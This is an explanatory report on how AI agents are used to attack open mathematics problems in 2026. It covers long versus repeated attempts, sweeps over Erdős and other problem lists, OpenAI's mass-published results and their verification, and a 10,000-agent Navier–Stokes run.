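Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), from Meta and several universities, made this kind of comparison on the Erdős problems in *h1*. Their loop resembles agent A's but has better tools for searching Lean's library and testing fragments of a proof. The model works on a file for a limited number of turns and submits it to a checker. If the checker rejects the proof, a second model call summarizes the session's verified progress, failed approaches and useful lemma names. The next session starts from the current file and this summary. Across all their experiments, some successful attempts used up to 1,123 summaries or lasted up to 95 hours.

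Moalla and colleagues took the six problems for which Tsoukalas and colleagues had published individual curves and used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took the solve rates and costs for AlphaProof Nexus from that earlier work. They plotted how often a single attempt succeeds as its budget grows, whereas Tsoukalas and colleagues had one point for a single attempt at a fixed budget.

| System | Solve rate on five problems | Mean cost of a success |
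|---|---|---|
| Agent A, groups of three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Agent D, one run | 76% | $317 |
| h1, one longer attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

The sixth problem, Erdős 125, is missing because all sixteen h1 attempts at it ended in Lean timeouts, and the cost of a success is undefined without one. Agent D did significantly better than the simple agents on this problem, so leaving it out, though reasonable for this measure, removes one of the two best cases for sharing. Counting it as a failure and weighting the six problems equally would lower h1's solve rate to about 69%.

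The difference in solve rate is also small enough, given the number of runs, that it could easily be due to chance. Agent D had ten runs per problem and succeeded in 38 of 50 (76%). If h1 had sixteen attempts at every problem, it succeeded in 66 of 80 (82.5%). The gap in cost is more convincing, though part of it probably comes from h1's better tools rather than from longer attempts.

A comparison within h1 removes that objection. Moalla and colleagues compared longer single attempts with groups of three h1 attempts, this time counting the money spent on failures. Single attempts reached a solve rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, while groups of three cost $202 to reach at least that rate. This is what one would expect when each new attempt has to repeat the same groundwork. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher solve rates than a single attempt. They conclude that the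 best balance depends on the budget and the problem, and is hard to set in advance.

During a long attempt in h1, the model can drop one approach and start another, so the attempt includes some breadth. It also has the advantage that its summaries record what has already failed. Results depend heavily on how the loop manages its history. On 100 undergraduate competition problems with a limit of $20 each, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 when it summarised after every turn, 72 when it did so every ten turns, and 60 when it did so every 200 turns. Summarising every turn throws away working context, and very long sessions seem to clutter it.

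The prompts also mattered. On all six Erdős problems, a single attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, although each of those six attempts had the same $150 limit. Among other things, the detailed prompts tell the model not to give up because a problem is open. An attempt that stops early leaves the rest of its budget unused, and six attempts that stop early for the same reason are not much better than one.

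Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open, and it settled eight. Its persistence also helped it find errors in the formal statements. It disproved the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem that Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, because the Lean statement was missing a condition.

### Research tasks that give a score at every step

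Unlike a Lean proof, an engineering project usually produces something that people can score before it is finished. In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published RE-Bench, which gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning tasks. With two hours in total per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

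In RE-Bench, METR spent the agents' longer budgets mostly on many short independent runs and kept the best. People worked in eight-hour attempts, so a 32-hour human budget meant the best of four attempts, not four days of one person's connected work. RE-Bench therefore compared short attempts with longer ones, and the longer human attempts gained more from extra time. The 2024 agents are far behind current ones, so the ratios no longer describe what AI systems can do.

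Later benchmarks have tested other ways of using a time budget. *From Search to Research* (Deng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchGym, which gives selected runs extra resources so that they can continue, and PostTrainBench, which tracks how results change with the time allowed. The paper's own study, done at the Chinese company StepFun, compares long runs, several short runs, and runs that change models halfway.

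The agents look for "factors", which are rules for ranking shares by expected return. Each of the 50 tasks takes an economic idea from a research report on the Chinese stock market. The agent turns the idea into code, tests it on prices from 2013 to June 2024, and revises it. A separate program then scores the result on prices from July 2024 to July 2026, which the agent never sees, and another model judges whether the code still expresses the original idea. Each cycle of work, testing and revision is called an iteration and starts with the code and notes from the previous one.

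All nine models scored higher after ten iterations than after three. Claude Opus 5 went from 75 to 93 points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much cheaper model, went from 65 to 83. More iterations could therefore make up for a weaker model. Most of the gains came from better returns, but for eight of the nine models the code had moved further from the assigned idea by the tenth iteration, so part of a long run's improvement can come from drifting away from the question.

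Deng and colleagues also gave three of the models five separate runs of two iterations each. For each model, they picked the run that did best on the earlier prices and scored it on the later ones. The chosen run beat a single run of ten iterations every time.

| Model | One run, 3 iterations | One run, 10 iterations | Best of five runs, 2 iterations each | Cost of the 10-iteration run (yuan) | Estimated cost of five short runs (yuan) |
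|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.4 | 83.4 | 89.8 | 3.25 | 4.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 14.31 | 24.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 37.4 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 55.86 | 84 |

The last column is a rough estimate that prices all ten iterations at the average for the first three. Early iterations cost more than later ones with all three models, so the five short runs probably cost 50% to 70% more than the long one. Some of the same researchers warn in a follow-up, *Auto-Alpha* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026), that equal numbers of iterations can cost different amounts. An equal budget would have covered about three short runs instead of five, and their lead might have shrunk or disappeared.

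Still, the best of five two-iteration runs scored 90, while a single one would presumably score below the 65 points that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached after three iterations. First attempts at the same idea must vary a lot in quality, and the tests on earlier prices were good at finding the better ones.

The run records suggest why starting again helps. When a factor stopped improving, the stronger models tended to change how they measured the underlying idea, while the weaker ones often kept adjusting time windows and thresholds around the same measurement and blamed the market for disappointing results. Rance and colleagues found the same pattern in contest mathematics, where models kept returning to their own earlier answers.

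Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment they call grafting, in which they swapped models after three iterations. The new model received the old one's code, test results and notes, then continued for seven more iterations. They used a strong model, GLM-5.3, and a weaker one, Qwen3.7-Plus.

| Iterations 1–3 | Iterations 4–10 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 | 92.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.4 |
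| Qwen3.7-Plus | GLM-5.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen3.7-Plus | 51.1 |

Starting from GLM-5.3's work raised the score of the weaker model, Qwen3.7-Plus, by about 25 points, so much of what a run learns does pass to another solver through files and notes. Starting from Qwen3.7-Plus's work lowered GLM-5.3's score by about 20 points, and seven iterations weren't enough to make up the loss. Deng and colleagues emphasise that starting with the stronger model and finishing with the weaker one beat the reverse order, but the difference is only four points and comes from a single pair of models. GLM-5.3 also added more when it took over, raising Qwen3.7-Plus's three-iteration score of 34 by 38 points, while Qwen3.7-Plus raised GLM-5.3's score of 67 by nine.

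Short runs did better in the factor study, while longer attempts did better at moderate budgets in h1. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. Two iterations are enough to produce a complete factor that a test can score, so every short run adds a candidate. On an Erdős problem, an attempt that stops halfway produces no proof, and other attempts can't use its partial results unless the system shares them, as agent D does.

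## Runs over thousands of open problems

Groups that run sweeps accept this waste and move on to the next problem on a long list. Between December 2025 and November 2026, several groups swept lists of open problems and reported 13, 372 and 2,616 results. These numbers aren't directly comparable because each group counted something different.

### The 700 open Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Erdős posed and tracks which are solved. In one week of December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 problems that the site then marked as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

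Aletheia writes solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and a built-in verifier checks them. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a summary of the research, the agent starts a problem over whenever the verifier finds a critical flaw. It stops when the verifier accepts a solution or it reaches its limit on model calls. Mathematicians then graded only the accepted solutions.

| Stage | Problems left |
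|---|---|
| Marked as open on the site | 700 |
| Verifier accepted a solution | 212 |
| Graders could call the solution clearly right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Answered the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 |

More than two thirds of the graded solutions were fundamentally wrong, although the verifier had accepted them all. The loop probably contributed to this, because each time the verifier rejects a wrong solution, the agent writes another, which the verifier may wrongly accept.

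In five of the 13 successes, Aletheia found that someone had already published a solution. In three more, it produced its own proof, and people later found an older one in print. It also settled one part of each of three multi-part problems. Only the remaining two, problems 652 and 1051, have complete and apparently new solutions, and the solution to 652 follows immediately from published results.

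Aletheia found apparently new solutions to 0.7% of the 700 problems and complete ones to 0.3%. These are the rates at which it proves open conjectures, not 1.9% (13 out of 700). Both rates could be too low, because the graders saw nothing from the other 488 problems, where the verifier may have rejected some correct solutions. They could also be too high. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, and it could fall further.

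On the site, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked for a published solution and didn't find one, and problems with that label have often already been solved. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had asked. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They think none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and they compare some to exercises for graduate students.

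Problem 1051 is the most interesting case. Feng and colleagues tentatively call it a slightly non-trivial problem of mild wider interest. Mathematicians later worked with Aletheia and another version of Gemini to generalise the sweep's solution, and the generalisation became a research paper.

The sweep of 353 Erdős problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues published in May 2026 had a success rate of 2.5%, counting only proofs that Lean accepted.

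### A fixed list and a fixed budget

In September 2026 Bloom and Epoch AI published a test that avoids most of these ambiguities. Adamczewski and Bloom started *FrontierMath Erdős* from 652 problems that were still open in August, and Bloom picked the 68 he considered most worthwhile for their interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help, and each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

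Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solved two of 68 problems (3%), and the other four solved none. With so few successes, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and a gap of two problems between models could easily be luck. If Astra had used its full budget every time, its run would have cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per solved problem.

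Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* lists this as a limitation, since formalising a breakthrough is a substantial extra task. A model could find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before producing a proof that Lean accepts.

By late October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, by anyone, with or without AI. All 17 solutions appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so the models can't have learned them in training. We can't calculate a second success rate from these solutions, because nobody knows how many attempts people and AI systems made or what they cost. But they show that a single $300 attempt per problem missed many problems that could be solved that autumn.

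### Ten results and one price

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in geometry, group theory, theoretical computer science and several other areas. Each solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the arguments to an internal version of Astra and gives a cost of roughly $2,000.

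Readers disagreed about what this price covered. Willison (2026), in his blog post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it as the cost of each result. OpenAI's announcement gives it as the price of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". By that wording, $2,000 is the total for all ten, or about $200 each.

On either reading, the figure leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Willison noticed that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had tried other major problems without success. The $2,000 also covers only the search for the arguments. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model later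 translated the arguments into Lean.

Epoch AI's test suggests how much the failures might add to the cost. At Astra's success rate there, ten solutions would take about 340 attempts and cost up to $102,000. The problems are different and the Lean work accounts for some of the gap, so this isn't an estimate of what OpenAI spent. But the $200 average is a poor guide to what a mathematician would pay to solve a problem she chose herself, because OpenAI picked the ten problems after it knew which ones the model had solved.

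### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model, roughly 4,000 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt.

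The 372 families equal 9.3% of the 4,000 problems posed, but not every family is a solved problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families and solutions to special cases for another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may also have solved some minor problems that don't appear in the release.

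As in August, the cost per result leaves out the problems that led to no published result. Leech and colleagues very roughly value three hours of ChatGPT Pro at $100 to $1,000. If the model also spent three hours on each of those problems, the whole run took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published family. The cost per family would be about eleven times as high, between $1,100 and $11,000.

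OpenAI hasn't published the problems its model failed to solve, which it says number in the thousands. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI set up had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

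The published figures also don't show how many times the model tried each problem. "One agent and one prompt" describes how a successful paper was produced, and it would still be accurate if OpenAI had run the same prompt ten times and kept the run that worked. If all the problems were equally hard, one attempt per problem with a 9.3% chance of success would solve about as many as ten attempts with a 1% chance each. The first case would show that short attempts by a strong model often succeed. The second would be an example of pass@k, where repeated attempts make up for a low success rate.

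Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that readers should treat "any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and other people can replicate the results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems, because open science works that way.

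It isn't clear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, part of the list consists of questions that no mathematician had tried, and solving one in ten of those is less impressive than solving one in ten problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

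The number of correct proofs is also uncertain. About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, but by 10 October, the date of the latest count by Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14. Readers found the mistakes in these 17 proofs within four days, so the number of flawed proofs may be higher. Later reports, including Infobae's at the end of November, still give three withdrawals, a figure that dates from early October. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

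Specialists disagreed about the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard University called the release the start of a new era for mathematics. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. With hundreds of manuscripts, specialists may need months or years just to find out which ones are right.

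### Correct answers to the wrong question

Left to Solve is a website where people can set their own AI agents to work on open problems. An 18-year-old engineering student in France built it in three nights, and it went online on 26 November 2026. Each agent takes a problem, works on it on its owner's computer and submits a proof, which Lean checks.

On launch day, Left to Solve listed 57,410 open problems, but only 1,939 of them had a statement in Lean that an agent could try to prove. Agents belonging to 119 people took 1,109 problems that day and sent in 520 proofs, of which Lean accepted 357. Most of the accepted proofs were of known results, and the site's count of open problems solved was zero. Four days later the count was 2,616, according to the Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

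If this is a count of distinct problems, it exceeds the number that had Lean statements at launch by nearly 700. People or programs must then have translated many more over one weekend, and hasty translation leads to mistakes. Tom's Guide reports that the site records cases in which agents gave valid proofs of incorrectly formulated questions, and that its categories for results include known results, misstated problems and proofs awaiting review. Many of the solved problems come from the OEIS, as do the conjectures in Adamczewski's benchmark. On 2 December, Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) noted that thousands of the accepted proofs still needed review, and that the site had already classified many as answers to the wrong question.

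A small mistake is enough to misstate a problem. Legendre's conjecture, for example, is that there is a prime number between n² and (n + 1)² for every positive whole number n. In Lean, the natural numbers start at zero. If the person who writes the statement leaves out the condition that n is positive, a solver can choose n = 0, point out that there is no prime between 0 and 1, and submit a disproof in a line or two. Lean will accept it because the statement as written is false. *From Solvers to Research* points out that a translation can compile, and even be provable, and still have a different meaning from the original.

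These mistakes also occur without Lean. Aletheia worked from problems in ordinary language, yet 50 of its 63 correct solutions were to problems other than the ones Erdős meant. In most cases the agent had interpreted a technical term in a legitimate but unintended sense. Sometimes the website had left something out. For problem 75, Aletheia gave a correct and non-trivial solution to exactly what Erdős had printed, but experts found that his formulation was flawed.

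Sweeps are especially prone to solving misstated problems because a misstated problem is usually easier than the real one. Suppose that 3% of the entries on a list of 10,000 are misstated in a way that makes them easy, and that a system can solve 1% of the others. It will return about 300 solutions to misstated problems and 97 to real ones, so three quarters of its successes are worthless. If a better system can solve 10% of the correctly stated problems, the worthless share drops to about a quarter. The error rate in the results therefore depends on the strength of the solver as well as the quality of the list. A mathematician who works on a single problem for years is much less likely to make this mistake, since she will notice if the problem becomes trivial.

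The student's website has a page called the "Graveyard" that lists every attempt an agent gave up on, with the reason. OpenAI hasn't published a list like this.

### Across the list or down into one problem

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says AI systems work across a list and solve whatever they can, while a person chooses one problem and works on it in depth. Tao similarly says that AI has breadth and people have depth. His image from March 2026, of machines that clear every wall up to two metres and none above it, describes this kind of breadth. In June, in an IEEE Spectrum profile that Willison quotes, he looked forward to "big mathematics", large collaborations in which people would do the creative parts and AI most of the technical labour.

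The evidence at the time fitted both descriptions. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that Aletheia's own developers thought it did well where broad knowledge across fields helped but lacked a specialist's depth. The right expert could have quickly settled most of the Erdős problems that Aletheia solved, if that expert had looked at them.

The later results are harder to explain as easy successes collected from a long list. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of the October run's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, and most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement by argument. If the run had collected only easy successes, one might expect most of them to be counterexamples, since a lucky guess can find one and a short calculation can often confirm it. The model also claimed solutions to 90 of 500 problems that other AI systems had ranked as the most important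 in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues put at least three of its results at the level of a Fields Medal, the highest honour for young mathematicians. If these proofs hold up, the model didn't solve only neglected problems.

But many of the proofs rely on existing techniques. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes Bloom, who thinks that AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with routes that a person might dismiss as not worth the time. He attributes this to AI combining "superhuman levels of patience with familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood was more critical in May of OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes her as saying that the literature contained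 very similar ideas that the proof hadn't credited.

Both observations support Tao's account of breadth, but they also make breadth harder to distinguish from depth. A model that applies techniques from fifty fields and keeps trying them in combination can reach results that would take one person years, because the person would have to learn the techniques first.

The most important test is the claimed result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in the vertical strip with real part between 0 and 1 have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions narrow higher up. The model's 199-page paper contains a claimed proof that no zeros have real part above 7/8. By symmetry, the strip would also have none with real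 part below 1/8, so the result would exclude zeros from a quarter of it. The number of primes below x would then differ from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). The proof comes with a Lean version, whose nine-line statement uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so a mistranslation is unlikely.

The mathematician Frank Calegari called this "a very strong intermediate result" and said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. Its depth is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI lacks depth. But the zeta paper is one of the exceptions to the standard procedure of one prompt and about three hours, along with a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Leech and colleagues infer that the zeta paper used far more computing. The deepest result in the release is therefore poor evidence for what short attempts can do, and it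 can't be counted as a product of the sweep.

Some papers in the release also build on others. One claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known the corresponding result for whole-number solutions since 1970. The new proof depends on two other papers in the release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. Four further papers cite the zeta result. A single agent may have proved each group of results together. If not, the model must have had access to its own earlier findings, so the 4,000 attempts were not all separate.

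Later in October, OpenAI's work on the Kakeya conjecture looked even more like sustained work on one problem. The conjecture concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. People had proved it in up to three dimensions. Engadget lists a solution in four dimensions among the results of 6 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October the company announced a proof for any number of dimensions. It isn't clear whether the second proof built on the first.

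Earlier work by people contributed to some of these results, though the announcements didn't make this obvious. In August, OpenAI's ten results included the first construction of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of symmetries or other operations that can be combined, and it is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can imitate it as closely as desired. Mathematicians had wondered for more than two decades whether every group is sofic. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But the group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers by people had prepared the way and showed the field wasn't at a stalemate. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians tried to give credit properly in their paper, and he blames the company's publicity for the exaggeration.

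In this case, a few human researchers had made progress on the problem, and the model then completed the solution. A sweep over thousands of open problems will always include some that recent work has brought within reach, and nobody has to identify them beforehand. The result still took more than one short attempt if the two preceding papers count as part of the effort.

Litt's contrast still describes sweeps well, but it now reflects how companies run their models more than what the models can do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November came from a sequence of steps on one problem, not from a sweep. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that, by his account, his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. Tao's division holds up better if depth includes understanding, because Alpöge acknowledged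 presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics.

### Which kinds of result gave way

The results of these runs fall roughly into four kinds, which ask different things of an attempt.

| Kind of result | Examples | What the solver has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions; Connes's rigidity conjecture | One object that breaks a general claim |
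| Construction or improved bound | Non-sofic groups; limits on sphere packing and on the size of binary codes | An object with a required property, or a better estimate than the current record |
| Transfer between fields or settings | Parallel repetition for quantum games | A known principle and a way to make it work elsewhere |
| New theory | Possibly the new sieve in the zeta paper | Concepts or tools that other people can use |

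Independent attempts are best suited to finding counterexamples, at least explicit ones. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a map given by polynomials has an inverse also given by polynomials if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in July Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and credited Claude Fable 5 with the discovery. Anyone can check such an example by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, so rejecting a thousand failed guesses takes almost no effort. Other counterexamples are much harder to check. Connes's rigidity conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in August, is about when an infinite-dimensional algebra determines the group it came from, and no short calculation settles that.

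Going by OpenAI's descriptions, six of the ten August results are bounds, meaning they improve an estimate or determine a best possible value. Two others disprove a conjecture or construct a new object, one is a transfer, and one, on two conjectures about networks, doesn't fit neatly into any of these kinds. Bounds give a system many ways to succeed, because any improvement on the record counts and the record shows where to start. But the improvements weren't all small. The new upper limits on binary codes, which are sets of strings of zeros and ones that stay distinguishable after a given number of errors, are exponentially better than the old ones.

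The clearest transfer is the theorem about quantum games. In these games, two players who can't communicate each answer a question from a referee, and they win or lose together. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that when ordinary players play many rounds at once, their chance of winning all of them falls exponentially. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of the same result for players who share entangled quantum particles. Such a proof requires knowledge of two literatures and a good deal of technical adaptation, which is the kind of work Bloom thinks models are well suited to.

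New theory is much harder to find in the record, partly because each problem in a sweep is a question with a definite answer. A checker can confirm the answer but can't assess whether a concept is useful, so any new theory is a by-product. The zeta paper introduces a new sieve, a method for estimating how many numbers survive when certain multiples are removed. But it describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and a commentator quoted by Leech and colleagues saw little originality in it. A better candidate would be OpenAI's claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. But the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't judge it.

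We can also recognise theory by what other people do with it. The model's counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture in May wasn't presented as a theory, but mathematicians and computer scientists turned it into a line of research. OpenAI lists five papers that followed from it within about ten weeks. One proves that another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers. Others apply the ideas to how much computers need to communicate with each other and how hard it is to find the two most distant points in a set.

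## Ten thousand agents on one problem: the Navier–Stokes case

In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work together on a single problem for days, whereas a sweep spends only a few hours on each problem. If many agents can replace years of work, we should see it in a run like this.

### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They include viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly and tends to even out differences in speed. Mathematicians want to know whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always stay smooth. If it doesn't, its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time, which is called a singularity or blowup. No real fluid can do that, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped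 describing the fluid.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put the question on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Its official description has four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem as posed. Under statements A and B, the fluid always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. The fluid fills infinite space in A, and its motion repeats in every direction, like a wallpaper pattern, in B. Under statements C and D, some smooth force can drive a fluid to a blowup in the same two settings. A and C could both be true, because only C allows a force.

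OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Its paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes a fluid that starts at rest and a smooth force that sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti as it speeds up. An infinite force would make a blowup trivial, so the hard part is keeping the force smooth. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all grow without limit, and they have to cancel so precisely that only a smooth force is left.

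People disagree about how much this settles. Liu calls the forced result "not the unforced Millennium Problem", and Gusev and Bernal Neira note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that most people take the problem to mean the version without a force. But the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled".

### How the run worked

Nearly everything known about the method comes from OpenAI's announcement, because the papers with the proofs don't describe it, as *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out.

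On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August, and they decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave them tools for running code and reading a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

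OpenAI also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and found a blowup with no outside force. The result surprised OpenAI's staff, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave those agents the Euler solution. During the run, they also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training.

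OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Staff later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to pick out the most useful insights from each group and passed these on in new prompts. One group that received such prompts, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

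The Euler agents can't have started before the first agents did, so they reached their solution no earlier than about hour 50. That left at most about 38 hours to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes.

### Why this was not independent sampling

None of the 10,000 agents made the kind of independent attempt that the pass@k formula assumes. Agents exchanged messages within their groups, the agents from other problems started with the Euler solution, and the winning group used insights that OpenAI had collected across groups. In each case, agents received partial results they hadn't found themselves.

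The agents on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they mostly worked alone and reported now and then. If 10,000 agents sent all the messages, each sent about 270 on average, or three an hour. Ten thousand agents make about 50 million pairs, so unless many messages went to several agents at once, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged one. Findings must have spread through group messages, intermediaries or OpenAI's new prompts, but the company doesn't explain which spread the most.

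If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of work between them. The real figure is lower if the group reached its full size only after the Euler solution. But no chain of steps behind the proof can have taken longer than 88 hours, so most of their work went into trying things outside the chain of successful steps. In the m-step model, ten agents who share each success have an advantage over a single solver, and OpenAI's run seems to have had the same advantage on a far larger scale. The agents kept results and built on them as a researcher does over years, but they took only days because many of them could look for each next step at once.

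The Euler solution's contribution is less clear. Scientific American reports that, according to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the model solved Euler using an entirely different method from that of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on similar problems. The Navier–Stokes proof, however, followed a method similar to theirs. If both statements are right, the second proof was probably not a simple extension of the first. The Euler solution may have mattered most because it showed OpenAI's staff where to direct their agents. That is still building on a partial result, though people did part of the work.

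The run also lacked the perfect check between steps that the m-step model assumes. OpenAI says Lean was used only after the agents had a complete argument. Until then they had to judge one another's claims, and a wrong claim could have misled thousands of them. They still reached a theorem that Lean accepted, which suggests that a strong model's judgement can be good enough to build on for a few days.

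People chose the problems, split up the statements, added the easier questions, moved the agents after the Euler result, replaced the model and merged the groups' findings. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have supplied a lemma, but people made the most important judgements about which partial results were worth following. That kind of judgement is a large part of what a mathematician learns over years. The rumour also helped, because it suggested that somebody had recently succeeded on a problem of this kind, which a researcher facing an open problem normally doesn't know.

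### What one run leaves open

The agents weren't independent, but that doesn't prove independent agents would have failed. Divided equally among 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens is 13 million each, enough for a long attempt. If each isolated agent had even a 0.03% chance of finding a proof with that budget, there would have been a 95% chance that at least one of the 10,000 found it. Nobody knows whether the chance was close to that high, because OpenAI didn't describe a comparison run with isolated agents. It also didn't report trying a hundred communicating agents for longer, so the case doesn't show that 10,000 were necessary.

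Such comparisons are expensive. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess that OpenAI's own costs were nearer $1 million. Ten repetitions would cost $65 million at public prices and would still give only a rough success rate.

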